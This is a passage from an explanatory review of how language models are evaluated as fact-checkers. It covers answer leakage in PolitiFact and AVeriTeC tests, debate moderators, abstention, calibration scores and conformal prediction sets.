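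The annotators' short answers are easier to use than ordinary web pages. In earlier tests with retrieved pages, the same 9B model was right on 50 of 100 claims in one sample and 39 of 100 in another. Always answering "refuted" would have been right on 66 and 60.

### A moderator that drifts to the middle

Judges can also overuse middle labels because of how a system presents the evidence. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DebateCV, in which one model argues that a claim is true and another argues that it is false, using the same evidence. A third model, the moderator, reads the arguments and gives one of AVeriTeC's four verdicts. Without training, the moderator overused the middle labels.

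Debate can help a judge avoid finding a conflict that doesn't exist. One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett had become a confirmed US Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. A single judge found sources that mentioned October 26 and October 27, and answered "conflicting evidence". The debate showed that the later date was when she took up her duties, and the moderator correctly answered "supported".

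Across 500 claims, however, the untrained moderator used the middle labels wrongly about twice as often as a single judge. For each verdict, the false rate below is the share of claims with a different reference label that received that verdict. All three judges used Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved evidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | False "not enough evidence" | False "conflicting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, untrained | 45.6% | 4.5% | 12.6% |
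| Debate moderator, untrained | 53.4% | 9.4% | 26.2% |
| Debate moderator, trained | 72.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

These rates amount to about 165 mistaken middle verdicts for the untrained moderator and about 79 for the single judge. He and colleagues report that the moderator gave such verdicts even when the evidence was sufficient to support or refute a claim. They suggest that it may have tried to agree with both debaters. Another possible explanation is the debate format. Every debate contains a case for the claim and a case against it, so a moderator that mistakes opposing arguments for opposing evidence would find conflicting evidence in every debate.

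The false rates come from tests with retrieved evidence, which can be incomplete. Some verdicts of "not enough evidence" may therefore have been reasonable, even though the annotators had found enough to decide. The untrained moderator's accuracy rose to 68.6% with the annotators' evidence, but He and colleagues don't report its false rates for that test.

The moderator was trained on debates about AVeriTeC's 3,068 training claims. It learned to reproduce its responses from debates where its verdict had been right. Where its verdict had been wrong, another model wrote a justification for the human verdict, and the moderator learned to prefer that response to its original one. After training, mistaken middle verdicts fell to about 16, and accuracy rose to 72.0% with retrieved evidence and 83.4% with the annotators' evidence.

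Most of the improvement seems to come from training on AVeriTeC rather than from debate. A single judge trained on the same dataset, without debates, reached 70.2% with retrieved evidence, 1.8 points below the trained moderator. Training may have taught both judges to weigh evidence better, but about 84% of the claims in the dataset are supported or refuted, so a moderator could also cut its mistaken middle verdicts by learning that those labels are rare. He and colleagues don't report how many of the 73 claims with a middle reference label the trained moderator recognised, and it could have reached 72.0% accuracy without recognising any of them.

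## Fifteen models on PolitiFact's own scale

Most of the models tested on AVeriTeC worked from evidence that researchers had gathered, but someone who asks a chatbot about a politician's claim depends on what the model remembers or finds online. DeVerna and colleagues measured how well models reproduce PolitiFact's six ratings from memory, with web search, and with summaries of PolitiFact's articles. Macro F1 ranged from 0.14 to 0.92, but the highest scores came from models that could read PolitiFact's verdict before giving their own.

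### Memory, web search and summaries

The main comparison tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and October 2024. DeVerna and colleagues left out the Flip-O-Meter ratings that LIAR had merged into the main scale. Each prompt gave the claim, its source and PolitiFact's definitions of the ratings, and offered "not enough information" as a seventh label.

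The models first judged the claims without summaries of PolitiFact articles, and four could search the web. They then judged the same claims with summaries. GPT-3.5 had written about 24,000 summaries, and a program supplied the three, six or nine closest in meaning to the claim. The closest six included the summary of PolitiFact's article on that exact claim 98% of the time.

The table gives macro F1 for some of the models, with six summaries in the last two columns. OpenAI's search results come from separate search versions of its models.

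| Model | Memory | Web search | Summaries | Summaries and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| o1 | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.91 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | Not tested | 0.89 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | Not tested | 0.38 | Not tested |

Answering from memory, every model except o1 scored between 0.14 and 0.32. GPT-4o matched 27% of PolitiFact's ratings, with abstentions counted as misses, while always answering "false" would have matched 31%. Models trained to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average than comparable standard models.

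Web search greatly improved the scores of OpenAI's models but slightly lowered those of Google's Gemini models. The Gemini models almost never included a link in their answers, and DeVerna and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble retrieving useful sources.

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, had the lowest score. It caught 78% of the mostly-false claims but almost none of the 907 half-true ones, and it used the half-true rating about 20 times at most. Its published precision and recall imply that it answered "mostly false" to about 4,300 of the 6,137 claims and was right 17% of the time. A program that rated every claim mostly false would be right 15% of the time, and its F1 on mostly-false claims would be 0.26, barely below Llama's 0.27.

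This model rated most claims "mostly false", whatever PolitiFact had found. Because "mostly false" is a middle label, a simple count of middle verdicts could overstate how well the model recognizes partial truth.

### The right information or the answer

The summaries improved macro F1 far more than switching models did. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by "whether they have access to the right information in the first place", rather than by how they reason about it. Stanford's summary for general readers, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, repeats this conclusion.

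*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* provides some independent support. In its tests on AVeriTeC and a set of climate claims, language models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with evidence chosen by annotators than with documents retrieved by a simple search.

The summaries used by DeVerna and colleagues, however, included the rating as well as evidence. Each one ended with the words "PolitiFact verdict" and the rating. GPT-3.5, which wrote the summaries, was also given the rating and told to focus on the article's main conclusion. A model being tested could therefore score well by finding the summary that matched the claim and copying the rating. A program that did this perfectly when given nine summaries would match 98% of the ratings, compared with 86% for GPT-4o.

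The results for half-true strongly suggest that GPT-4o copied PolitiFact's ratings. With search and six summaries, it gave a rating of half-true to 97% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated half-true. Other fact-checking organisations give exactly the same rating as PolitiFact only about two-thirds of the time, and agreement is lowest for claims near the middle of the scale. A judge that weighed the evidence itself should therefore have found half-true one of the hardest ratings to match, but it was one of the easiest for GPT-4o, as we would expect if the model could read PolitiFact's rating.

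Copying doesn't explain every verdict. The same model gave about 300 of the 821 pants-on-fire claims a different rating, usually "false". The right summary was missing for only about 120 claims across all ratings, so in many cases the model must have been given the "pants on fire" verdict and chosen a milder one. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.38 with six summaries, so even finding and using a stated verdict was difficult for a very small model.

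The web search results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o with web search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. Even if it copied the rating correctly in all of those, it must have matched PolitiFact's rating in at least 57% of its other answers to reach its overall accuracy of 77%. That is about twice its accuracy from memory. It may have found good evidence elsewhere, or found the rating repeated on another site. It may also have read PolitiFact's article without citing it, since 36% of its answers contained no link.

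Finding an existing fact-check is a sensible way to learn whether a viral claim is true, and the strongest models use one well when they have it. The high scores are much weaker evidence of how models handle claims that nobody has checked. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that most of the claims they tested predate the test and that models may do worse on breaking news.

Researchers call this problem leakage, because the answer leaks into the material a judge must evaluate. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) argued that a realistic test needs evidence that is sufficient to refute the claim and does not come from an existing fact-check. None of the datasets it surveyed met both conditions.

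### Removing the verdict

The most direct test would give the same models the same summaries with the verdict removed. The rest of the summary may also state PolitiFact's conclusion, so deleting the last line wouldn't be enough. A researcher could also swap the verdicts. If a summary explains that the mayor's hospital lost 140 nurses while hiring 100 but ends with the verdict "true", a model that answers "true" is probably following that verdict.

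In Shah's version of the first method, GPT-4o mini went through fact-checkers' articles and deleted every sentence that stated or strongly implied the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B then judged 80% of 190 English claims correctly. But 181 of those claims were refuted, so always answering "refuted" would have scored 95%. Shah didn't test the models on the original articles, so the effect of removing the verdicts is unknown.

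A judge can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that models' verdicts often stayed the same after the supporting evidence was removed. A test with the verdict removed should therefore include a condition with no summaries, to show how much the model already knows.

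### Blocking sources

Another approach is to let the model search but hide the published fact-check. In *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this with 588 PolitiFact claims sampled from LIAR-New. They used only true and false as labels and counted half-true as true. The table gives macro F1 out of 100.

| Model | No search | Search without PolitiFact | Search with PolitiFact |
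|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.9 | 66.9 | 70.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 |

GPT-4 kept about 70% of its gain from search when it couldn't use PolitiFact, even though PolitiFact was its most common source when available. This suggests that search can help without the original article, but GPT-4's margins of error were 6 to 9 points either way, so the effect could be much larger or smaller. Other sites may also have repeated PolitiFact's findings, and GPT-4's training data extended beyond the dates of all the claims. The experiment used only two labels, so it couldn't show whether GPT-4 would still recognise half-truths.

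Sahitaj and colleagues also blocked other fact-checking sites and any search result that mentioned words such as "PolitiFact", "fact-check" or "debunk". In their five-label test, search raised the best model's accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points, compared with 50 points for GPT-4o in the study by DeVerna and colleagues, where the model could read PolitiFact's articles. Leakage probably explains much of the difference, but Sahitaj and colleagues also used a different model and gave it short extracts from a single search, without letting it refine the query.

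Researchers can also exclude pages published after the claim, but search engines do this badly. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested date filters on forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one retrieved page directly revealed the answer. Some pages had changed since their publication date, and others linked to newer stories. Copies of pages saved before the claim was made would be safer.

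AVeriTeC has a similar problem, although its annotators were meant to use only pages published before each claim. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, found reliable dates for 2,232 pieces of its evidence, 19% of which were newer than the claim. They removed pages from fact-checking sites and had Qwen3-14B judge 2,513 claims labelled supported or refuted. The model was right on 75.3% with no evidence, 78.2% with evidence dated before the claim and 84.4% with all the evidence.

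The gap of about 6 points between the last two figures overstates the benefit of hindsight. For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found no evidence dated early enough, so they were comparing some evidence with none. Among the remaining claims, the gap was 3.1 points, and part of that may come from older pages they couldn't date.

### Memory and new claims

A model can still remember a verdict from training when sources are blocked. To test for this, Lu and Setiawan replaced the names in AVeriTeC claims with placeholders and gave Qwen3-14B no evidence. The share of supported claims that it recognised as supported fell from 42% to 13%. The share did not fall for GPT-2 XL, whose training data ended in 2017, before nearly all the claims were made. Lu and Setiawan conclude that Qwen had mostly been recalling outcomes.

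Recalling an outcome is different from recalling a fact-checker's verdict, though. One of the claims was that Kanye West was running for president in 2020. That he ran is ordinary knowledge that a human fact-checker would also use, and nobody could judge the same claim about an unnamed rapper. GPT-2 XL is also a weak comparison, because even with the names included it was less accurate than a program that always answered "refuted".

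Claims newer than a model's training data avoid some of this difficulty. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 901 claims from fact-checks published in the last three months of 2025. It had six models write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared their evidence with that in the real article. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims were potentially checkable from older knowledge. For example, a model could reject the claim that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 Senate run using his birth year and the minimum age for senators.

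When the models could search the web, macro F1 was up to 11 points higher on these familiar claims than on the others. On the 154 claims that seemed unfamiliar to all six models, none scored above 56 out of 100 with three labels. Fact-checkers had already published articles about these claims on the web. A stricter test would have models judge claims before any fact-check appears.

*VeriTaS* comes closer to that standard by excluding pages published after each claim. It measured how often models correctly classified claims from early 2026 as sound, uncertain or compromised. The compromised category includes misleading omissions.

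| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 60% |

GPT-4o's gain is doubtful because its error on the benchmark's finer scale rose slightly, from 0.83 to 0.84. The newer models improved on both measures, but they may still have received some later pages or earlier fact-checks of similar claims. Language models also wrote about half the claims by correcting false ones, and these may be easier to judge than ordinary true claims.

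Another option is to use reference labels that a model can't simply copy from a fact-checker. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) derives true and false labels from Community Notes. Adding web search to step-by-step reasoning raised Grok 4.3's macro F1 from 72 to 84 out of 100. However, the notes and the pages they cite are public, so a model could still get the answers from them. In *Fact-check?* (2026), hired fact-checkers rated posts specially for the test. Grok 3 agreed with them on 57.9% of 188 posts, about as often as they agreed with one another (59.3%).

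These studies support DeVerna and colleagues' view that better access to information helps, at least for recent models choosing between broad verdicts. They give no reason to expect a macro F1 near 0.90 on PolitiFact's six ratings when a model can't find PolitiFact's own verdict. The 40.5% accuracy on five labels that Sahitaj and colleagues reported is a more relevant starting point, although newer models with better search tools may well exceed it.

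### When models declined to rate a claim

DeVerna and colleagues told the models to answer "not enough information" if the summaries weren't relevant to the claim. The models typically did so on fewer than 10% of claims. They often rated a claim when the matching summary was missing and abstained when it was there.

The matching summary was missing for only about 3% of claims, so a model that abstained on 10% could be right in at most three out of ten abstentions, even if it caught every missing summary. The models did worse than this limit because they also missed many of the cases where they should have abstained. Their precision and recall were both low, but the separate figures are hard to interpret because the paper's description swaps the usual definitions of false positive and false negative.

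These results depend on how DeVerna and colleagues defined sufficient evidence. They counted the evidence as sufficient if the supplied summaries included one of PolitiFact's article on that exact claim, and as insufficient otherwise. They acknowledge that there is no objective standard for when a model should abstain. If the mayor's claim about nurses had no matching summary, an article on the hospital director's identical claim might settle it, as might the model's own memory or a web search. A model that used such information to give the right rating would still be marked wrong for not abstaining.

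Abstaining is harder to defend when the matching summary is present, because the summary states the verdict. Even strong models seem to have done this often. With nine summaries, GPT-4o matched 86% of the ratings, but its average precision across the six labels was 0.97. It was usually right when it gave a rating, so probably about half or more of its misses were abstentions.

The models abstained nearly twice as often on pants-on-fire claims as they did overall. The program also found the matching summary less often for these claims. DeVerna and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that models may detect when retrieval fails. Alternatively, ridiculous claims may make models more likely to abstain, whatever the summaries contain. Comparing abstention rates for pants-on-fire claims with and without a matching summary would help separate these explanations.

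## Whether confidence in a graded verdict can be trusted

A judge that has to rate every claim can still flag doubtful verdicts by stating its confidence in each one. These warnings are useful only if the confidence is calibrated. On a graded scale there are several ways to check calibration, and a judge can pass one check while failing another.

### Calibration with three labels

The simplest check on a judge that gives a probability to each of true, half-true and false looks only at its most probable label. The judge has top-verdict calibration if that label matches the reference as often as its probability implies. For example, labels given 80% should match 80% of the time. Overconfidence in one label can cancel out underconfidence in another. The judge in the invented test of 100 claims passed this check with 66% confidence in every verdict, although only a third of its half-true verdicts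 were right.

Label-by-label calibration applies the same test to every probability, including those of labels the judge didn't choose. Among claims given a 30% probability of half-true, 30% should have half-true as their reference label. Full calibration is stricter still and tests all three probabilities together. Among claims given probabilities of 45% for true, 10% for half-true and 45% for false, the reference labels should divide in those proportions.

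A judge can be calibrated for each label separately and still give misleading forecasts. The table shows an invented example with 100 claims for each forecast.

| Forecast | Reference: true | Reference: half-true | Reference: false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% true, 50% half-true | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 50% true, 50% false | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| 50% half-true, 50% false | 0 | 70 | 30 |

The judge gave true a probability of 50% on 200 claims, and 100 of them were true. Half-true and false were also correct half the time when the judge gave them 50%. But of the claims it rated "50% true, 50% false", 70% were false.

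Full calibration rules this out but is hard to test. If a judge rounds its probabilities to the nearest 10%, it can make 66 different forecasts with three labels and 3,003 with PolitiFact's six. With six labels, even 10,000 claims would average only about three per forecast, so researchers mostly check calibration for the top verdict or for each label separately.

Calibration also doesn't measure whether a forecast is informative. In a collection where 20% of claims are true, 20% half-true and 60% false, a program that gives those figures as its probabilities for every claim is perfectly calibrated in all three ways, but its forecasts don't distinguish the false claims from the others.

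### Scoring the whole forecast

The ranked probability score rewards a forecast for being both calibrated and informative, and it takes the order of the labels into account. It looks at each boundary on the scale in turn. With three labels there are two boundaries, one between false and half-true and one between half-true and true. At each boundary, the judge's probabilities imply a chance that the reference label lies on the false side. The score takes the gap between that chance and what happened (1 if the label does lie on that side, 0 if it doesn't), squares it and adds up the results. Using F and H for the probabilities of false and half-true:

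score = (F − a)² + (F + H − b)²

Here a is 1 if the reference label is false and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the label is false or half-true and 0 if it is true. Lower scores are better. Some researchers divide the total by the number of boundaries, which would halve every figure below.

The 45/10/45 judge of the mayor's waiting-time claim assigns a probability of 0.45 to the false side of the first boundary and 0.55 to the false side of the second. If the reference label is true, the score is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and by symmetry it is the same if the label is false. If the label is half-true, the score is 0.45² + (0.55 − 1)² = 0.405.

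| Forecast (true / half-true / false) | Score if true | Score if half-true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% / 10% / 45% | 0.505 | 0.405 | 0.505 |
| 5% / 90% / 5% | 0.905 | 0.005 | 0.905 |
| 85% / 10% / 5% | 0.025 | 0.725 | 1.625 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows the score when a judge puts all its probability on one label. The score then equals the number of steps between the verdict and the reference label. This is the same distance penalty under which a 45/10/45 judge does best to answer half-true. That judge expects a penalty of 0.90 if it puts everything on half-true, and 0.9 × 0.505 + 0.1 × 0.405 = 0.495 if it reports its real probabilities. Reporting 5/90/5 to look decisive would raise the expected penalty to 0.815.

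Under this score, a judge does best on average by reporting its actual probabilities. Suppose its probability that the label lies on the false side of a boundary is p, but it reports r. Its expected squared error at that boundary is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is smallest when r equals p. A judge scored on its full forecast therefore can't improve its expected score by using half-true to express doubt.

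Under this score, the 45/10/45 forecast does best when the reference label is half-true, the outcome the judge thought least likely, because half-true is only one step from either of the other labels. A researcher might mistake this for skill at spotting partial truth. The Brier score, where lower is better, squares the error on each label separately and ignores their order. It gives the same forecast 0.515 if the claim is true and 1.215 if it is half-true. It is the better choice when the middle label means "not enough evidence", since that label does not fall between true and false.

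### Forecasting the facts or the fact-checker

All these measures compare a forecast with a reference label, but on a graded scale a careful fact-checker could often have chosen a different label. Suppose the mayor's hospital hired 100 nurses while 90 left, and the judge has conclusive evidence for both numbers. If PolitiFact's editors would rate such claims half-true 60% of the time and mostly true otherwise, a calibrated judge has to report 60% confidence in half-true. The other 40% reflects uncertainty about which rating the editors would choose, which further research on the hospital would not remove. A judge that reported 95% because the facts were certain would count as overconfident.

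Calibration can therefore also depend on whose labels the researcher uses. Suppose that a judge's verdicts at 90% confidence match PolitiFact 90% of the time, and that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* agree on 64% of those claims, as they did in Lim's sample. The judge can then match the *Post* on at most 74% of them, which is the 64% where the organisations agree plus the 10% where the judge departs from PolitiFact. It might match as few as 54%. The same judge would look well calibrated against PolitiFact's labels but badly overconfident against the *Post*'s.

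This matters less at the ends of the scale, where fact-checkers mostly agree and a confident error is more likely to be a factual error. For half-true verdicts, a researcher could collect ratings from several fact-checkers and score the judge against their split. If a claim divides them two to one, the best forecast is 67/33. This scoring is fairer, but it still tests how well the judge predicts opinions.

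### Where a model's confidence comes from

Researchers have no single agreed measure of a language model's confidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares three: the average probability of the words in the model's response, a score the model states when asked, and the probability it assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. To help readers, the researchers rewrote the least confident answers to sound uncertain, but this didn't work well because the models often gave no sign that their answers were wrong.

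Other tests are more encouraging. Moon's small models had usable information about their own accuracy, though they rarely used it. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026), which studies judges that may abstain, sums up earlier research by calling confidence "only imperfectly aligned with correctness".

The confidence a model states can be useless for telling its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether language models can tell real citations from invented ones, a task with known answers. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 both had a median confidence of 0.95 whether they were right or wrong. Their average confidence was only 0.008 and 0.001 higher, respectively, on correct verdicts, so no cut-off could have identified the verdicts that needed a human check. Agreement between models was also a poor guide. Two of the models gave the same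 verdict on 894 of 1,119 entries, and both were wrong on 274 of those (31%), mostly because they flagged real citations as fake.

Typed decision models, a newer type of model, return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text, so one could return 45/10/45 without being asked for its confidence. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight of these models on choosing the better of two answers and found that good calibration doesn't protect against bias. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. If emotional wording has a similar effect on fact-checking, a judge calibrated on neutral wording could be badly wrong about angry social media posts.

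### Five leading models on 997 claims

Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, published in July 2026, contains the largest recent collection of confidence scores for verdicts on a graded truth scale. Lenz sells fact-checking, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a single chatbot is unreliable. It took 1,000 claims that its users had submitted since May, rewrote them to remove emotional and ambiguous language, and gave them to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5, all with web search. Each model gave a short analysis, a verdict and a confidence score from 1 ("completely uncertain") to 10 ("fully certain"). Lenz excluded three claims because one model returned no usable verdict.

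The labels were true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false and false. The prompt defined "mixed" as having both accurate and inaccurate elements and put minor omissions under "mostly true". It had no label for missing evidence. Lenz left out an abstention option because models differ in how willing they are to use one, and because abstaining would leave the user without a result. Models were meant to express doubt through the confidence score instead. A model with no data on the mayor's claim about medication errors would therefore have to choose one of the five labels and give it a low confidence score.

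Low numbers were rare. Across all verdicts, 76% came with a confidence of 9 or 10, but the share depended heavily on the label.

| Verdict | Times used | Confidence of 9 or 10 | Claims with a majority for it | Unanimous majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2,433 | 92% | 502 | 54% |
| Mostly true | 941 | 49% | 129 | 5% |
| Mixed | 306 | 46% | 30 | 7% |
| Mostly false | 517 | 55% | 76 | 11% |
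| False | 788 | 84% | 148 | 51% |

All five models agreed on 365 claims, or 37%. On 23% of claims, two verdicts were at least two steps apart, and on 34 claims one model answered true while another answered false. For example, two models rated "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world" false, two rated it mostly true and one rated it true.

The models agreed least often on "mixed". Only 30 claims had a majority for it, and just 2 of those were unanimous. These counts imply that at most 40% of "mixed" verdicts matched the panel's majority, compared with at least 84% of "true" verdicts.

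Small errors alone can produce this pattern, even if the models interpret "mixed" correctly. Like half-true in the three-label test by Sahitaj and colleagues, "mixed" is a narrow label between two others, and it accounts for only 6% of verdicts.

The hidden-score model described earlier gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose all five models place each claim on one scale, small independent errors make up a fifth of the variation in their readings, and the labels take up the same shares of the scale as in Lenz's data.

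| Majority verdict | Unanimous in Lenz's data | Unanimous in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| True | 54% | 57% |
| Mostly true | 5% | 3% |
| Mixed | 7% | Under 1% |
| Mostly false | 11% | 1% |
| False | 51% | 38% |

The calculation reproduces the gap between the ends of the scale and the middle without assuming that models find partly true claims especially hard. If anything, the models agreed on "mixed" more often than it predicts, with a majority for "mixed" on 30 claims instead of about 10. Perhaps some claims have one part that is plainly right and another that is plainly wrong, and several models spotted both. With just 30 claims, this is only suggestive.

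Lower confidence in middle verdicts could be reasonable, because a judge who is slightly unsure how true a claim is should be less confident in a label that covers a narrow range than in one that covers a wide range. The drop from 92% to 46% might therefore reflect good calibration. It might also mean that models choose the middle verdict when they are unsure, and the confidence scores can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

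### What agreement can reveal about calibration

No human labelled Lenz's claims, so the study can measure how often models agree but not how often they are right, as Lenz acknowledges. Their disagreements still limit how accurate they can be. If each claim has exactly one correct label, at least one model is wrong when four of the five models agree, at least two when only three agree, and at least three when no label has a majority. At least 1,130 of the 4,985 verdicts must therefore be wrong, so at most 77% can be right.

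The models' average confidence was 9.0 out of 10. If a 9 means a 90% chance of being right, they were overconfident by at least 13 percentage points, whatever the correct labels are. But the prompt never tied the scores to percentages. The estimate also counts at least one error whenever models split between "true" and "mostly true". On 400 of the 632 claims with any disagreement, the verdicts were only one step apart, so a reader who accepts either of two neighbouring labels would find far fewer errors.

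High confidence can also be compatible with frequent disagreement. The models disagreed on 36% of the 451 claims where they all reported confidence of 9 or 10. Five judges that were each right 92% of the time, with independent errors, would disagree on 34% of claims, so the models' confidence on those 451 claims could be about right. Their verdicts differed by two steps or more on only 3% of those claims, compared with 54% of the claims where at least one model reported 6 or less.

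Lenz concludes that confidence is informative across the whole panel but unreliable for a single model. However, the published counts suggest that Claude's confidence alone was fairly useful. Claude gave a confidence score of 6 or less to 121 of the 149 claims where at least one model did. Even if all the other 28 claims involved a large disagreement, at least 43% of Claude's 121 did too, nearly double the rate for the whole collection. Someone who used only Claude could have treated a low score as a sign that other models might well differ, but not as evidence of which model was right.

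The verdicts labelled "Claude" come from two models. Claude Fable 5 gave no valid answer on 145 claims, and Lenz passed those to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered all but three. About one in seven of the verdicts recorded for Fable therefore came from Opus 4.8.

The models agreed less on confidence than on verdicts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 for confidence and 0.77 for verdicts. Gemini gave a confidence score of 10 on 69% of claims and Claude on 18%. If one model habitually gives higher scores than another, alpha falls even when both would rank the claims in the same order of certainty, so the 0.44 doesn't prove that the models disagree about which claims are doubtful. Still, a 9 from one model can't be treated as equivalent to a 9 from another.

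Gemini probably sometimes gave a confidence score of 1 to mean 100%, as on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave a 1 on 24 claims and never used any score from 2 to 7. All 24 of those verdicts were a plain true or false, and the published percentages imply that at most 3 of the claims had a disagreement of two steps or more. If this interpretation is right, the study recorded some of Gemini's most confident answers as its least confident ones, which would also have lowered alpha.

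A first version of the study, from May 2026, seems to show much more disagreement, but Lenz warns that the figures from the two versions can't be compared. In May, at least one model dissented on 67% of claims, alpha for verdicts was 0.64, and some model answered true while another answered false on 21% of claims, compared with 3% in July. The May version used different claims and models, three of its five models had no web search, and the prompt asked for a label without reasoning. It also had four labels, with "misleading" as the only one between mostly true and false. Any of these differences could have reduced the number of flat contradictions in July, so the drop doesn't show that models improved in those two months. In both versions, unanimous verdicts were mostly plain true or false, and the narrow-label calculation suggests that this would happen with almost any graded scale.

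Lenz ran each model only once, so running each several times on the same claims would help separate noise from real differences of judgement. Human labels would help more, because a researcher could then check whether "mixed" verdicts at confidence 9 are right more often than those at confidence 6.

### Prediction sets

Another approach is to let the judge return a prediction set, which is a list of labels built to contain the reference label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The list should be longer when the judge is less confident. The usual way to build these sets is conformal prediction, which uses the model's raw probabilities and guarantees the chosen rate even if those probabilities are badly calibrated.

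The method needs calibration claims, which are claims with known reference labels. One simple version, with 99 calibration claims and a target of 90%, works as follows.

1. The model gives a probability to each label for every calibration claim.
2. For each claim, the researcher computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the reference label. A high score means that the model was surprised by the label.
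3. The researcher sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new claim, the set includes every label whose score is 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new claim is drawn from the same mix as the calibration claims, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore falls at or below the 90th smallest calibration score at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the set includes the reference label.

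| Forecast (true / half-true / false) | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 45% / 10% / 45% | True, false |
| 5% / 90% / 5% | Half-true |
| 40% / 35% / 25% | True, half-true |
| 32% / 36% / 32% | True, half-true, false |

The first judge's set is {true, false}. Under distance penalties, the same judge would answer half-true, the one label that the set excludes. The set means that the claim is probably either right or wrong and that the judge can't determine which. The second judge's set, {half-true}, means that the judge rated the claim as flawed.

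The labels in a set can also suggest where the uncertainty comes from. If a set contains half-true and mostly false, the judge may have all the facts, and the uncertainty may be only about where PolitiFact would draw the line. A set that contains true and false but nothing between them is hard to explain that way, since careful fact-checkers seldom disagree by the full length of the scale. Some versions of the method forbid gaps in sets of ordered labels, so they would have to add half-true to the first judge's set, which would remove this clue.

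*Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) applied this approach to exam-style questions, and the sets were larger in subjects where the model was less accurate. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, Nechita (2026) extended it to PolitiFact by treating the six ratings as the options of a multiple-choice question. Nechita tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on more than 10,000 claims from 2007 to January 2026, using three ways of computing the score in step 2.

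When the models had no evidence, sets of labels built to include the correct one 90% of the time typically contained both true and false labels. Nechita concludes that the models couldn't reliably tell true claims from false ones on their own at that coverage level. When the models could read PolitiFact's article about the claim, the sets became much smaller, small enough to be useful to a human fact-checker. PolitiFact's articles normally state the rating, so much of this improvement may come from the models reading the published verdict.

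Sets that span the scale are weaker evidence against a judge than they seem, because 90% is a demanding target. A judge that gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, 10% of being half-true and 20% of being false clearly favours true, but it has to list both true and false to reach 90% by its own estimate. The same judge might produce much smaller sets at a target of 70%.

However, a model can reach the target without any skill. In LIAR-RAW, 8% of claims are rated pants on fire, so a program that ignored the claim and always listed the other five ratings would reach 92% coverage. Only the size and content of the sets show whether a model has learned anything, and by that standard these two models did badly without the article. Both are small and date from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

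### Who gets the 90%

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) states that, for multiple-choice answers, the set is guaranteed to contain the correct option with at least the chosen probability. This coverage is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all claims but not necessarily for each label. Suppose that a fifth of the claims are half-true. If the sets contain the reference label for 97.5% of the other claims but only 60% of the half-truths, overall coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. A fact-checker who relied on the sets would miss 40% of the half-truths even though a 90% guarantee had been met.

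A model that rarely gives half-true a high probability will often leave it out of its prediction sets, and accurate sets for plain falsehoods can keep overall coverage high despite these omissions. This is a realistic danger for middle labels. A researcher can prevent it by computing a separate threshold for each label from calibration claims with that label. Half-true would then get a lower threshold and appear in more sets, including many where it doesn't belong. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, describe a similar tension in the related task of filtering false statements out of a model's text. They find existing methods either so conservative that they discard many true statements or too simple to capture differences between groups.

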